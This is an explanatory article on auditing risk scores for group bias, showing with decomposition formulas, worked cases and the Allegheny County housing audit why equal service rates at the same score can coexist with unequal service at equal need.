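# Why equal service rates at the same risk score do not rule out bias

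## Three ways to compare how two groups are served

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely something bad is to happen to a person, or how likely an inspector is to find something wrong with a case. Public agencies use such scores to decide who comes first when they cannot help or check everyone. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) lists pretrial detention, immigration detention, child maltreatment screening, public health and welfare eligibility among the fields where predictions increasingly inform decisions.

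Because a score can work against a racial or other group, agencies and outside researchers audit it. A common check is whether people from two groups who have the same score are equally likely to get the service. Equal rates are good evidence that staff apply the score evenly, but they are no evidence that the score is right for both groups. If the score is too low for one group, its members can get the service less often than equally needy people in the other group, even when the rates at each score are equal.

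### From a record to a place in the queue

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used two tools to rank homeless people for supportive housing. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes both. Until 2020 a county worker interviewed each client with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). The interview took about 45 minutes, covered drug use, risk-taking and mental health diagnoses, and produced a score from 1 to 16.

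In 2020 the county switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which in most cases needs no interview because it draws on records the county already holds. These include jail and court records, child welfare cases, use of physical and mental health services, and earlier contact with homeless services. Race is not among the inputs. Three statistical models each estimate the chance of one event in the 12 months after the assessment:

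- a jail stay;
- a hospital stay for a behavioral health problem, paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes;
- four or more emergency room visits paid for by Medicaid.

Each model gives a score from 1 to 20. The tool sorts the three scores into bins, adds them up and converts the sum into a final score from 1 to 10, with 10 as the highest risk.

Even clients with high scores must qualify for a housing program, and eligibility depends on factors such as chronic homelessness, disability, veteran status and fleeing domestic abuse. Staff check which programs each client qualifies for, and a coordinator puts eligible clients on waitlists. When a housing provider has an opening, it asks the county for a referral and enrolls the client. Clients drop off the list if staff cannot reach them for 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or a street outreach program. Cheng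 and colleagues count an assessment as served once a provider enrolls the client, even if the client has not yet moved in. A group's service rate is the share of the group that reaches enrollment.

In other settings, fewer steps separate the score from the decision. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual arrangement in public policy, in which an agency that can act on only a limited number of cases ranks them all by score and takes that many from the top. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a health system that fast-tracks the top few percent of patients into a program of extra help and drops the bottom percentiles from consideration.

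Either way there are two stages, which Mitchell and colleagues write as functions. The first turns what the agency knows about a person, v, into a score, s = ψ(v). The second turns the score into a decision, d = f(s). In Allegheny County, eligibility rules and the upkeep of the waitlist also affect the decision. Unfairness can enter at both stages. A model can underestimate one group's need, and a caseworker can favor one of two clients who have the same score. An auditor who looks only at how staff use the score will not catch a fault in how the model produced it.

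### Overall, at the same score, at the same need

An auditor with data on who received the service can compare two groups, A and B, in three ways, which differ in what the auditor holds fixed.

The simplest comparison holds nothing fixed:

P(served | A) against P(served | B)

The vertical bar reads "given", so P(served | A) is the probability that a member of group A receives the service. The difference between the two groups' rates is the marginal disparity. It shows who receives the service, but not why. In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) discuss cannabis charges in Washington State, where the American Civil Liberties Union reported that a Black adult was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanor charge. They argue that this ratio alone cannot distinguish police targeting from a difference in how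 many people use cannabis. They accept equal overall rates as the right standard for some public goods, such as places in public secondary schools, because every family has the same claim to them.

An auditor can instead compare people who have the same score:

P(served | score = s, A) against P(served | score = s, B), for every score s

When the two rates match at every score, the system has conditional parity. Often too few people share a single score, so auditors pool neighboring scores into a score band. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, treat scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 8 as medium and 9 or 10 as high.

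Comparing service rates at the same score shows whether staff apply the score evenly. Suppose white clients who score 7 get into housing programs more often than Black clients who score 7. The gap may come from staff discretion or an eligibility rule applied after scoring, or from chance in a small sample. Mitchell and colleagues use the term single-threshold fairness for the standard that people with the same score should be treated the same, whatever their group. They add that a single cutoff is the best rule for both groups only if the score is close to each person's true probability of the outcome. Equal service rates at the same score cannot show whether the score meets that condition. In Allegheny County, Black and white clients with equal interview scores were equally likely to get housing services, but white clients had a higher service rate overall.

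The remaining comparison holds real need fixed:

P(served | need = n, A) against P(served | need = n, B), for every level of need n

This difference, the equal-need gap, shows whether people in equal need fare equally. Health researchers have used this idea for years. The US Institute of Medicine defines a health care disparity as a difference in services between racial and ethnic groups that is not justified by differences in health status or clinical need. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a study of how promptly people with dementia are diagnosed, follows that definition by comparing patients of similar age, cognition and general health.

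The equal-need gap can be zero even when the marginal disparity is large. If a larger share of one group is in need, a system that serves exactly the people in need will serve that group at a higher rate. Ritov and colleagues make this point about their cannabis case, where even perfect prediction produces unequal overall rates if the underlying behavior differs between groups.

One objection to judging an agency this way is that nobody can see need at the moment of decision. Mitchell and colleagues report an argument of this kind, that a fairness test should group people by the prediction because it is all the decision maker knows at the time. That seems a reasonable defense of a caseworker, but a weaker one of the agency, which chose the score and can check later how well the score performed. Mitchell and colleagues themselves consider a comparison at equal outcomes closer to the viewpoint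 of the people the model evaluates.

### Label, yardstick and calibration

Few databases record need, so developers train a model to predict something that an agency or insurer does record. This recorded outcome is called the label. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues describe, the label is each patient's medical costs over the next year. The yardstick is the measure of real need that an auditor tests the score against. For the same patients, it would be how sick they become.

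Sick people run up medical bills, but costs understate how sick Black patients are. Black patients who need care are less likely to get it, so they cost less than white patients who are just as sick. The model predicted costs accurately for both groups, so it gave Black patients scores that were too low for how sick they were. A score is biased if it is systematically too low or too high for one group, relative to the need or risk it should measure. Obermeyer and colleagues also describe a different cause of bias, in which a model is trained to predict the right target but performs worse for one group, often because its developers had little data on that group. In their experience, a badly chosen target is far more common.

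A score has calibration across groups when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E(outcome | score = s, A) = E(outcome | score = s, B), for every score s

Here E stands for the average. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, checked calibration for COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants awaiting trial from 1 to 10, using data from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of the white defendants and 61% of the Black defendants reoffended, so a 7 meant nearly the same thing in both groups. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024) point out in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* that when calibration fails, identical scores mean different things for each group.

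The result depends on which outcome the auditor uses. In the Broward County data, "reoffended" means that the police arrested the person again. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that heavier policing of minority neighborhoods may lead to more arrests of Black people than of white people who commit the same crime. A score can then pass the test against arrests and still understate the risk that white defendants pose. They think the problem is smaller for serious violence, where the racial make-up of arrests is in line with victims' reports. The medical cost score had a worse form of this weakness, because it did well when tested against costs but badly when tested against patients' health.

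Calibration against a sound yardstick does not fully rule out bias. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a decision maker can protect a favored group by ignoring information about its members, so that high-risk members get an average score while the scores remain calibrated. Mitchell and colleagues also summarize a mathematical limit. Unless the outcome is equally common in the two groups or the model predicts perfectly, a calibrated score cannot give the groups equal average scores both among people who go on to have the outcome and among people who do not. An auditor therefore has reason to measure the equal-need gap directly, even when a score is well calibrated.

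### Benefits and burdens

Housing and extra medical care are benefits, so a group is harmed when its scores are too low. Many scores instead select people for burdens, such as fraud investigations or tax audits. For a burden, the service rate is the share of a group that the agency selects, and a high rate is a disadvantage. A group is then harmed when its scores are too high, because they lead to more investigations than its real risk warrants.

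The same formulas work for punitive programs. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) applies the idea to fraud detection, where an auditor could compare how often people from two groups are investigated when they have the same history of fraud convictions. But Saleiro and colleagues advise that the main concern in punitive programs is people whom the agency selects without cause, while in assistive programs it is people in need whom the agency passes over.

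Some decisions are hard to class as a punishment or a benefit. Saleiro and colleagues class a housing inspection as punitive because it can lead to fines and repair bills. The owner would agree, but a tenant with a broken boiler might see the inspection as help. Mitchell and colleagues note that a loan, which looks like a benefit, can damage the credit record of a borrower who can't repay it. An auditor therefore has to decide whose interests to consider before reading a gap in service rates as an advantage or a disadvantage.

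### What the fairness literature calls these comparisons

Computer scientists call equal overall rates demographic parity or statistical parity. The usual name for equal rates among people who share some relevant factor is conditional statistical parity, which comes from Corbett-Davies and colleagues. They defined it for pretrial detention, where the detention rate should be the same in each racial group once an analyst controls for a limited set of "legitimate" risk factors, such as the number of prior convictions.

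The idea predates the name "conditional statistical parity". Corbett-Davies and colleagues credit papers from 2012 and 2013, but an earlier version appeared in 2011 in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, a data-mining conference paper by Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders. They imagined a university that admits 36% of its male applicants and 24% of its female applicants only because more women apply to medicine, where competition is stiffer for everyone. They saw no discrimination in that difference. Their term was "conditional discrimination-aware classification", which *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) treats as another name for conditional statistical parity.

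Ritov and colleagues used the shorter name conditional parity, and *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) credits them with coining it. They also showed that demographic parity and several other criteria share the same formula and differ only in what they condition on. The older names remain in use, for instance in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

| What the auditor holds fixed | Names for equal rates in the literature |
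|---|---|
| Nothing | Demographic parity, statistical parity, independence |
| A factor that counts as legitimate | Conditional statistical parity, conditional demographic parity |
| The true outcome | Equalized odds, separation; equal opportunity, if the comparison covers only people with the favorable outcome |

In the examples from these papers, the legitimate factor is a plain fact, such as a conviction or the program a student applied to. An auditor who uses a risk score instead assumes that the score is a good reason for serving people differently, which is the point in dispute. The early papers contain warnings about this. Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that the historical data are free of redlining, meaning discrimination through another attribute such as a postal code, and they leave the choice of an acceptable factor to the law or to experts. Ritov and colleagues call the test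 vacuous when the factor is a proxy for the group itself. More recently, *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) makes the general point that an analyst has to justify the choice of what to hold fixed on grounds outside the formula.

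## How equal treatment at each score can leave a group worse served

A group's overall service rate depends on the scores its members get and on how often people with each score get the service. An agency that serves two groups at the same rate at each score can still serve one group less often overall, because more of that group's members have low scores.

### Splitting the overall gap into two parts

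In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula for comparing the death rates of two populations. One population can have a higher death rate because its people die more often at each age, or because more of them are old. The formula measures how much each reason contributes to the difference. The same formula works for service rates, with risk scores in place of ages.

Let p_A(s) be the share of people in group A with score s who get the service, and let f_A(s) be the share of group A that has this score. The group's overall service rate, R_A, is a sum over all scores:

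R_A = Σ_s p_A(s)·f_A(s)

Group B's rate, R_B, has the same form. The marginal disparity then splits exactly into two sums:

R_A − R_B = Σ_s [p_A(s) − p_B(s)]·f̄(s) + Σ_s p̄(s)·[f_A(s) − f_B(s)]

A bar stands for the mean of the two groups, so f̄(s) is halfway between f_A(s) and f_B(s). The sum that contains p_A(s) − p_B(s), the rate part, measures how differently the two groups fare at the same score. The sum that contains f_A(s) − f_B(s), the score part, measures how much the two groups' scores differ.

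Multiplying out the terms for a single score confirms the formula. The rate part is ½(p_A f_A + p_A f_B − p_B f_A − p_B f_B), and the score part is ½(p_A f_A − p_A f_B + p_B f_A − p_B f_B). Adding them cancels the mixed terms and leaves p_A f_A − p_B f_B, which is what this score contributes to the overall gap.

Conditional parity means that p_A(s) = p_B(s) at every score. It makes the rate part zero and puts no limit on the score part. Any gap that remains comes entirely from the scores:

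R_A − R_B = Σ_s p(s)·[f_A(s) − f_B(s)]

Economists study wage gaps with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a close relative of Kitagawa's formula. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) gives the usual names for its parts. The "explained" portion is due to differences in the groups' characteristics, such as schooling, and the "unexplained" portion is whatever remains. These names can mislead when the characteristic is a risk score. An agency with perfect conditional parity could truthfully report that scores explain 100% of the gap between two groups. This would be true even if the scores were wrong, so it would not defend the agency until someone had shown that they were right. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) adds that decompositions of this kind are not designed to answer causal questions.

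### From need to score to service

To find out whether the scores are right, an auditor has to bring need into the formula. Suppose the agency decides by score alone, so that two people with the same score have the same chance of service however needy they are. Among members of group A with need n, the service rate is then

P(served | need = n, A) = Σ_s p(s)·P(s | need = n, A)

where P(s | need = n, A) is the chance that a member of A with need n gets the score s. Both groups face the same p(s), so an equal-need gap can only come from the chances of getting each score. If equally needy people in A and B have the same chances, the gap is zero. If equally needy people in B tend to get lower scores, and higher scores bring more service, then people in B get the service less often. The error in the score carries straight through to the decision.

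Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, built a general theory around this distinction. They define direct discrimination as different treatment of people from two groups about whom the decision maker has the same information, and total discrimination as different treatment of equally qualified people from the two groups. They show that at each level of qualification, total discrimination is the sum of direct discrimination and systemic discrimination, which arises indirectly because equally qualified people come with different information. Suppose "qualified" means in need and the information is a risk score. Equal service rates at each score then mean there is no direct discrimination, so the entire gap in service rates between the two groups' members in need is systemic.

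In their example, a nurse gives each patient a risk score of low, medium or high, and a doctor uses the score to decide who gets a cancer screening. If the nurse tends to give Black patients lower scores than white patients with the same medical history, fewer Black patients may get the screening even though the doctor applies the same cutoff to everyone.

Some errors in a score do no harm, though, because an error affects the decision only if it moves people across a cutoff where their chance of service changes. Suppose the doctor screens everyone who scores medium or high. In one example from Bohren and colleagues, 20% of white patients score medium and 30% score high, while 30% of equally qualified Black patients score medium and 20% score high. Half of each group gets the screening, so the Black patients' lower scores make no difference. If only 20% of the Black patients score medium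 and 20% score high, then 40% of them get the screening, compared with 50% of the white patients.

The choice of weights in a decomposition affects how much of a gap is attributed to a double standard. In the earlier example, half the patients in each group score medium or high. If the doctor still screens all of these white patients but now screens Black patients only if they score high, the screening rates are 50% for white patients and 20% for Black patients, a gap of 30 percentage points. Weighting by the white patients' scores attributes 20 points to the double standard and 10 to the difference in scores. Weighting by the Black patients' scores attributes all 30 to the double standard. Kitagawa's method, which uses the mean of the two groups, attributes 25 points to the double standard and 5 to the scores.

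None of these answers is wrong, and *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists further options, such as weighting by group size. But the choice can change an analyst's conclusion, and in a typical Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition it can even reverse it, according to *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026). The choice makes no difference under exact conditional parity, because p(s) is the same for both groups and every version gives the same score part. An auditor who finds small differences at some scores should try more than one set of weights.

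### Case 1: a score that is too low for one group

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 400 of them in high need. The agency uses a risk score to sort everyone into a high or a low band. The high band includes 80% of group A's high-need people, but only 50% of group B's. It also mistakenly includes 20% of A's low-need people and 10% of B's. In both groups, the agency serves 60% of the people in the high band and 10% of those in the low band.

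| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-need people in the high band | 320 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Low-need people in the high band | 120 of 600 | 60 of 600 |
| Everyone in the high band | 440 | 260 |
| People served from the high band (60%) | 264 | 156 |
| People served from the low band (10%) | 56 | 74 |
| Overall service rate | 32% | 23% |

The rate part of the 9-point gap is zero, so the score part accounts for all of it: 0.6 × (0.44 − 0.26) + 0.1 × (0.56 − 0.74) = 0.09.

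Among high-need people in A, the agency serves 60% of the 320 in the high band and 10% of the 80 in the low band, or 200 of 400 people (50%). In B, it serves 60% of the 200 in the high band and 10% of the 200 in the low band, or 140 of 400 (35%). So 60 high-need people in B miss out on a service they would have received if the score had placed B's high-need people in the high band as often as A's. The agency also serves a smaller share of low-need people in B (15%) than in A (20%).

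With only two bands, the gap between the groups equals the difference in service rates between the bands, here 50 points, times the difference between the groups in the share of people who reach the high band. For high-need people this is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 points. If the agency served everyone in the high band and nobody in the low band, the gap among high-need people would double to 30 points. An agency therefore does more harm when it follows a biased score more strictly, even though it still fully satisfies conditional parity.

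Conditional parity limits how much caseworkers can make up for the error, even though they can often see that a client is worse off than the score suggests. Suppose they could spot need perfectly and, within each band, always chose high-need people first, while serving the same share of each band as before. All 320 places that go to A would then reach people in high need, and so would all 230 places that go to B. The service rates among high-need people would rise to 80% in A and 57.5% in B, but the gap would widen from 15 points to 22.5, because B's low scores leave it with fewer places.

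Staff could close the gap only by breaking conditional parity. If the agency served 87.5% of B's members in the high band and 12.5% of those in the low band, B's service rates would be 50% for high-need people and 20% for low-need people, the same as A's. But an auditor who compared people with the same score would find a gap of 27.5 points in the high band and might accuse the agency of favoring B. So if the score is flawed, unequal rates at the same score don't prove unfairness either. An agency may have legal reasons to avoid a rule that gives two people with the same score different chances because of their group, and repairing the score is the more natural remedy.

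There is also experimental evidence that people correct too little for a biased score, even when they know about the bias. Bohren and colleagues had 100 online workers count zeros in tables. They randomly assigned the workers to two groups and biased a measure of each worker's performance up or down depending on the group. Other participants, the recommenders, saw this measure and earned money for guessing the worker's true performance. A third set of participants, the evaluators, saw only the recommenders' assessments. When participants knew exactly how the measure was biased and that the groups were random, recommenders offset some of the bias but left most of it, and evaluators made no statistically significant adjustment. Caseworkers rarely know this much about the errors in a score, so an agency probably shouldn't count on them to correct for those errors.

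### Cases 2 and 3: a gap without bias, and bias without a gap

An overall gap does not prove that a score is biased. In case 2 the score is perfect, so the high band contains exactly the people in high need, who make up 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The agency again serves 60% of the high band and 10% of the low band. Group A's overall rate is 35% and group B's is 25%, because a larger share of A's members are in high need. This gap is slightly larger than in case 1, but the agency serves 60% of high-need people and 10% of low-need people in both groups, so the equal-need gap is zero.

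Case 3 has a biased score but no visible gap. It keeps the scoring errors of case 1, but now 850 of B's 1,000 members are in high need, while A still has 400. The score puts half of those 850 (425 people) and 10% of the other 150 (15 people) in the high band, for a total of 440, the same as in A. The two groups therefore have the same distribution of scores, the same service rates at each score and the same overall rate of 32%. But 50% of high-need people in A get the service, compared with 35% in B, as in case 1. B has more than twice as many high-need people as A but gets no more of the service. If the score worked as well for B as it does for A, B's overall rate would be 45.5%.

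| | Case 1: score too low for B | Case 2: accurate score, more need in A | Case 3: score too low for B, more need in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall service rate, A and B | 32% and 23% | 35% and 25% | 32% and 32% |
| Gap at the same score | None | None | None |
| Service rate in high need, A and B | 50% and 35% | 60% and 60% | 50% and 35% |
| Service rate in low need, A and B | 20% and 15% | 10% and 10% | 20% and 15% |

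Kitagawa's formula also works with levels of need in place of scores. In case 3, lower service at equal need reduces B's overall service rate by 11.25 points. This is the average of a 15-point gap among high-need people and a 5-point gap among low-need people, weighted by their average shares of the two groups (62.5% and 37.5%). B's greater need raises its rate by the same amount, which hides the bias. In case 1 the whole 9-point gap comes from unequal service at equal need, and in case 2 the whole 10-point gap comes from a difference in need.

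Case 3 also shows that equal score distributions don't establish that a score treats two groups alike, even when an auditor has found conditional parity. An unbiased score produces equal distributions only if the groups are equally needy. If one group is much needier, equal distributions suggest that the score understates that group's need.

More data of the same kind would not help an auditor detect bias. Suppose a perfect score put 44% of A and 26% of B in the high band because those were the true shares in high need. The overall rates would be 32% and 23%, and every count by group, score and service would match case 1. The same records would then fit both a biased score and a perfect one. Likewise, the records in case 3 would look the same if the score were perfect and 44% of each group were in high need. So an auditor cannot tell whether a score is biased by comparing overall service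 rates, rates at the same score, or both. The auditor needs information about need from outside the score.

Allegheny County's old questionnaire produced figures like these. Cheng and colleagues found that 17.6% of white clients and 14.5% of Black clients got a place in a housing program. The average questionnaire score was 8.4 for white clients and 7.5 for Black clients, and there was no gap in placement rates between white and Black clients with the same score. These numbers alone fit case 1 and case 2 equally well. The researchers wrote that equal rates at the same score do "not imply an absence of racial disparity", but they based this on a separate measure of risk, which indicated that the questionnaire tended to underestimate the risk of Black clients.

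### The score as a step between group and decision

The arithmetic has a causal explanation. A person's group can affect the service they receive through several paths. One path runs from group to need, from need to score, and from score to service. If one group is poorer or sicker, its members will need more help, get higher scores and receive more of the service. Few people would call that bias. Another path runs from group to score without passing through need, and this is how the medical cost score is biased. Other paths bypass the score, as when a caseworker favors one group among clients with equal scores.

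*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) sets out the rules for reading such diagrams. A variable that lies between a cause and its effect is a mediator. Holding a mediator fixed blocks the path through it, so the comparison leaves out any effect that travels along that path. If a researcher compared the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers only among people with equally damaged lungs, smoking would look less deadly than it is, because lung damage is one of the ways smoking kills.

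A risk score is a mediator in the same sense. Comparing people with the same score blocks both paths that pass through it, the harmless one that begins with need and the harmful one that begins with a scoring error. Only the paths that bypass the score remain, so the comparison is a good test of caseworkers. The overall comparison mixes the effects of all the paths. A comparison at equal need blocks the path through need and keeps the path through the scoring error, which is the one in question. *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, covers the general form of the mistake, included-variable bias. The proof requires only that group and the adjusted factor are correlated, not that one causes the other.

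In case 3, the two paths through the score have opposite effects. B's greater need raises its scores, and the scoring error lowers them by the same amount. Baer and colleagues note that effects along separate paths can cancel, but rarely do so exactly unless someone has built the example that way. Case 3 is built that way, with 850 high-need members in B to make the overall rates equal. A much rougher match could still hide the problem. With anywhere from 750 to 950 high-need members in B, the overall rates would differ by no more than 2 points, and many auditors would see little cause for alarm, even though the gap among high-need people would still be 15 points.

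The three comparisons can also be seen as different choices about which people count as equally deserving. Bohren and colleagues argue that any study of discrimination has to make this choice openly. If everyone counts as equal, total discrimination is the overall gap. If people with the same underlying need count as equal, it is the equal-need gap. If people count as equal only when the decision maker has the same information about them, total discrimination equals direct discrimination, and systemic discrimination is zero by definition. An auditor who compares only people with the same score has therefore ruled out bias in the score before looking at any data.

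Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the paths. They asked 208 hiring managers to rate invented résumés for an entry-level job on a scale of 1 to 10. In an earlier study by the sociologist Devah Pager, 34% of white applicants and 14% of equally qualified Black applicants advanced in the application process for such jobs. To reflect this difference, the researchers gave entry-level work experience to two of every six résumés with white names, but to only one of every six with Black names. They also made a set with Black names that had as much work experience as the white set.

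When the résumés differed only in the name, the managers rated Black applicants 0.08 points lower, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the résumés also reflected the earlier discrimination, the difference was 0.46 points, even though the researchers had told the managers about Pager's findings. Most of that difference came from the missing work experience, although the estimate for its effect, 0.39 points, was significant only at the 10% level. Comparing only applicants with the same résumé would have shown almost no difference in ratings.

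### How this differs from Simpson's paradox

Some readers may suspect that the overall gap in case 1 is misleading because of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data is split into groups. The standard advice is to distrust the combined figures, which here would mean trusting the comparison at the same score.

The best-known example is the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate programs admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants for fall 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six admitted significantly fewer men. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Almost two-thirds of the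 applicants in English were women, compared with 2% in mechanical engineering. After adjusting for department, the researchers found that the university had admitted 60 more women than expected. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, did a similar calculation for the six largest departments, where the raw rates were 45% for men and 30% for women. With the same mix of departments for both sexes, the rates became 39% for men and 43% for women.

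Bickel and colleagues explained the effect with two invented departments. "Machismatics" admits half of its 400 male and 200 female applicants. "Social warfare" admits a third of its 150 male and 450 female applicants. Each department treats men and women alike, but overall 45% of the men and 38% of the women get in. As in case 1, the rate part of Kitagawa's formula is zero, and the full gap of 7 points comes from which departments men and women applied to.

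The two cases differ in what the analyst holds fixed. Berkeley applicants chose their departments, and each department made its own decisions, but the agency assigns risk scores, so members of group B did not choose to be in the low band. The Berkeley analysis also explicitly assumes that the men and women who apply to a given field are equally qualified, so comparing applicants within a department amounts to comparing them at equal merit. The matching assumption for a risk score, that people with the same score are equally needy, is false in case 1. In the low band, 27% of B's members are in high need, compared with 14% of A's, and a calibration test should detect this difference.

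Bickel and colleagues also used their invented departments to warn that totals can hide bias. If machismatics admitted 50 too few women and social warfare admitted 50 too many, the overall count would show no bias. The rate part can likewise be zero because A does better at some scores and B at others. To establish conditional parity, an auditor therefore has to check each score or band separately.

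Even at Berkeley, the comparison within departments tested only the admissions committees, which it largely cleared of bias. An applicant's sex could also affect the decision through the choice of department, and Bickel and colleagues did not regard that choice as free of bias. They thought upbringing and schooling had steered women away from mathematics and toward crowded, poorly funded fields, and they cautioned that their analysis gave no grounds for assuming that the rest of the educational system was fair.

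## The audit of housing priority in Allegheny County

Allegheny County replaced its housing questionnaire with a new tool in 2020. Researchers could run the new tool on the records of people the county had ranked with the old one, which gave them an unusual chance to check a risk score against an outside measure. Cheng and colleagues compared the two scores for single adults to test whether the questionnaire had underestimated Black clients' risk. They also followed what happened after the switch, when the two racial groups' scores became similar but their service rates still differed.

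### The questionnaire and its replacement

The VI-SPDAT was the most common assessment tool in American homelessness services, and local systems need an assessment tool to qualify for federal money. Allegheny County had used it since 2015, according to the *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS). Fewer than one in three households assessed in a year entered a housing program, so a client's score mattered a great deal.

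The questionnaire's vendor decided how much each answer counted and published little about its reasons. The score also depended on what clients remembered and were willing to tell a county worker. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at the Auckland University of Technology, built the replacement tool. Its report, *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020), found that many people with a jail record said they had never been in jail, with early signs that these denials were not random. If one group is more guarded with officials than another, its members will get lower scores at the same level of need.

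The questionnaire was also a poor predictor. The AUC, a standard measure of prediction, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have an event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%. The questionnaire's AUC was between 57% and 59% for the three events that the new tool predicts. Cheng and colleagues also cite research from elsewhere, by Petry and colleagues (2021) and Cronley (2022), as evidence that the questionnaire was racially biased. Petry and colleagues studied its link with returns to homelessness among single adults. By the end of 2020, the organizations that maintained the questionnaire had announced that they would phase it out.

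The developers of the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) wanted to predict future homelessness, but the county's records show only contacts with shelters and outreach teams, not nights on the street. They built three trial models to predict these contacts. The people these models ranked highest were no more likely than others to die within a year, so the developers doubted that the models had found the people in most danger. They also dropped a model of drug treatment, because getting treatment is partly a good sign. That left jail stays, psychiatric hospital stays and frequent emergency room visits as the tool's three labels. The developers used deaths as an outside check and found that clients with the top AHA score were 3.6 times as likely to die within a year as everyone else. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) gives a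 lower figure, about twice the risk.

AHA works badly for people with few local records, so the developers also made a survey called Alt-AHA. They took the old questionnaire, removed 39 questions that staff disliked asking or found repetitive, and kept those that best predicted the same three events. Workers must use the survey in any of four situations:

- the client's identification number in the county database is less than 90 days old;
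- the client moved to the county within the last 90 days;
- the client has not lived there consistently;
- the client is fleeing domestic violence.

Workers sometimes use the survey for other reasons, which they must record. The county computes an AHA score for every client. If a client also has a survey score, the higher of the two counts, so the survey can move a client up the list but not down.

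### What the researchers compared

Cheng and colleagues analyzed 6,542 assessments from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before AHA's launch in August 2020. They excluded families and young people, whose priority rules are more complicated, and people who were neither Black nor white, who accounted for 3.2% of assessments. For clients assessed with the earlier questionnaire, they ran AHA retrospectively on the county's records.

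| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the switch** | | |
| Assessments | 2,176 | 2,147 |
| Average questionnaire score (1–16) | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average AHA score, computed later (1–10) | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Service rate | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| **After the switch** | | |
| Assessments | 1,141 | 1,078 |
| Average AHA score | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Took the Alt-AHA survey | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Service rate | 19.5% | 23.3% |

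The researchers also used logistic regression, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of service while holding other factors fixed. The first version of each model included only race, score and time period. Later versions added age, gender and facts that affect eligibility, such as chronic homelessness, disability and veteran status, and then the year and season of the assessment.

### Equal rates at the old score

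Before the switch, clients with higher questionnaire scores were much more likely to get a place, with no racial gap at the same score. AHA scores, which nobody had at the time, were almost unrelated to who got a place.

The two tools ranked people very differently, with a correlation of only 0.22. A weak questionnaire need not favor either race, because random errors would affect both groups alike. But the average white client scored 0.9 points higher than the average Black client on the questionnaire, about a third of a standard deviation, while the same Black clients scored slightly higher than the white clients on AHA. Cheng and colleagues therefore concluded that the questionnaire underestimated Black clients' risk, which would make it an example of case 1.

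The researchers could test this more directly by treating AHA as the measure of need and comparing service rates among clients with the same AHA score. Before the switch, white clients with an AHA score of 9 or 10 got places more often than Black clients with those scores. In the simplest regression, the coefficient for Black clients in this high-risk band is −0.52, with a standard error of 0.21. It measures how much worse Black clients fared relative to white clients in the high-risk band than in the low-risk band, where the estimate for Black clients is 0.09. Adding the two gives −0.43, so high-risk Black clients had about 35% lower odds of service than high-risk white clients.

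The coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the model includes eligibility factors, but its size hardly changes. It goes from −0.52 to −0.47, and then back to −0.51 once the model also includes the year and season. The result moves just past the usual cutoff because the standard error grows from 0.21 to 0.26, so the loss of significance doesn't show that eligibility explains the gap. With all the controls in place, the data are consistent with anything from no extra disadvantage to one twice as large as the estimate.

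Other versions of the analysis give mixed support. When the researchers used the full range of AHA scores instead of three bands, Black clients' disadvantage grew with the score, and this pattern was significant with every set of controls. In the fullest model, Black clients had about 37% lower odds of service than white clients at a score of 10. When the researchers compared scores of 9 and 10 with all lower scores, the estimates again pointed to a greater disadvantage for high-risk Black clients, but they were smaller and never significant. In a simpler model that covers both periods and leaves out clients who took the survey, Black clients had about 15% lower odds of service than white clients with the same AHA score after all the adjustments, and this difference was significant.

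If AHA measures need well, these results make it likely that there was a racial gap in service among clients with equal need. The finding that this questionnaire underestimated Black clients' need also depends on AHA, but equal service rates at the same risk score would not rule out bias even if AHA were a poor measure.

### Is AHA a good measure of need?

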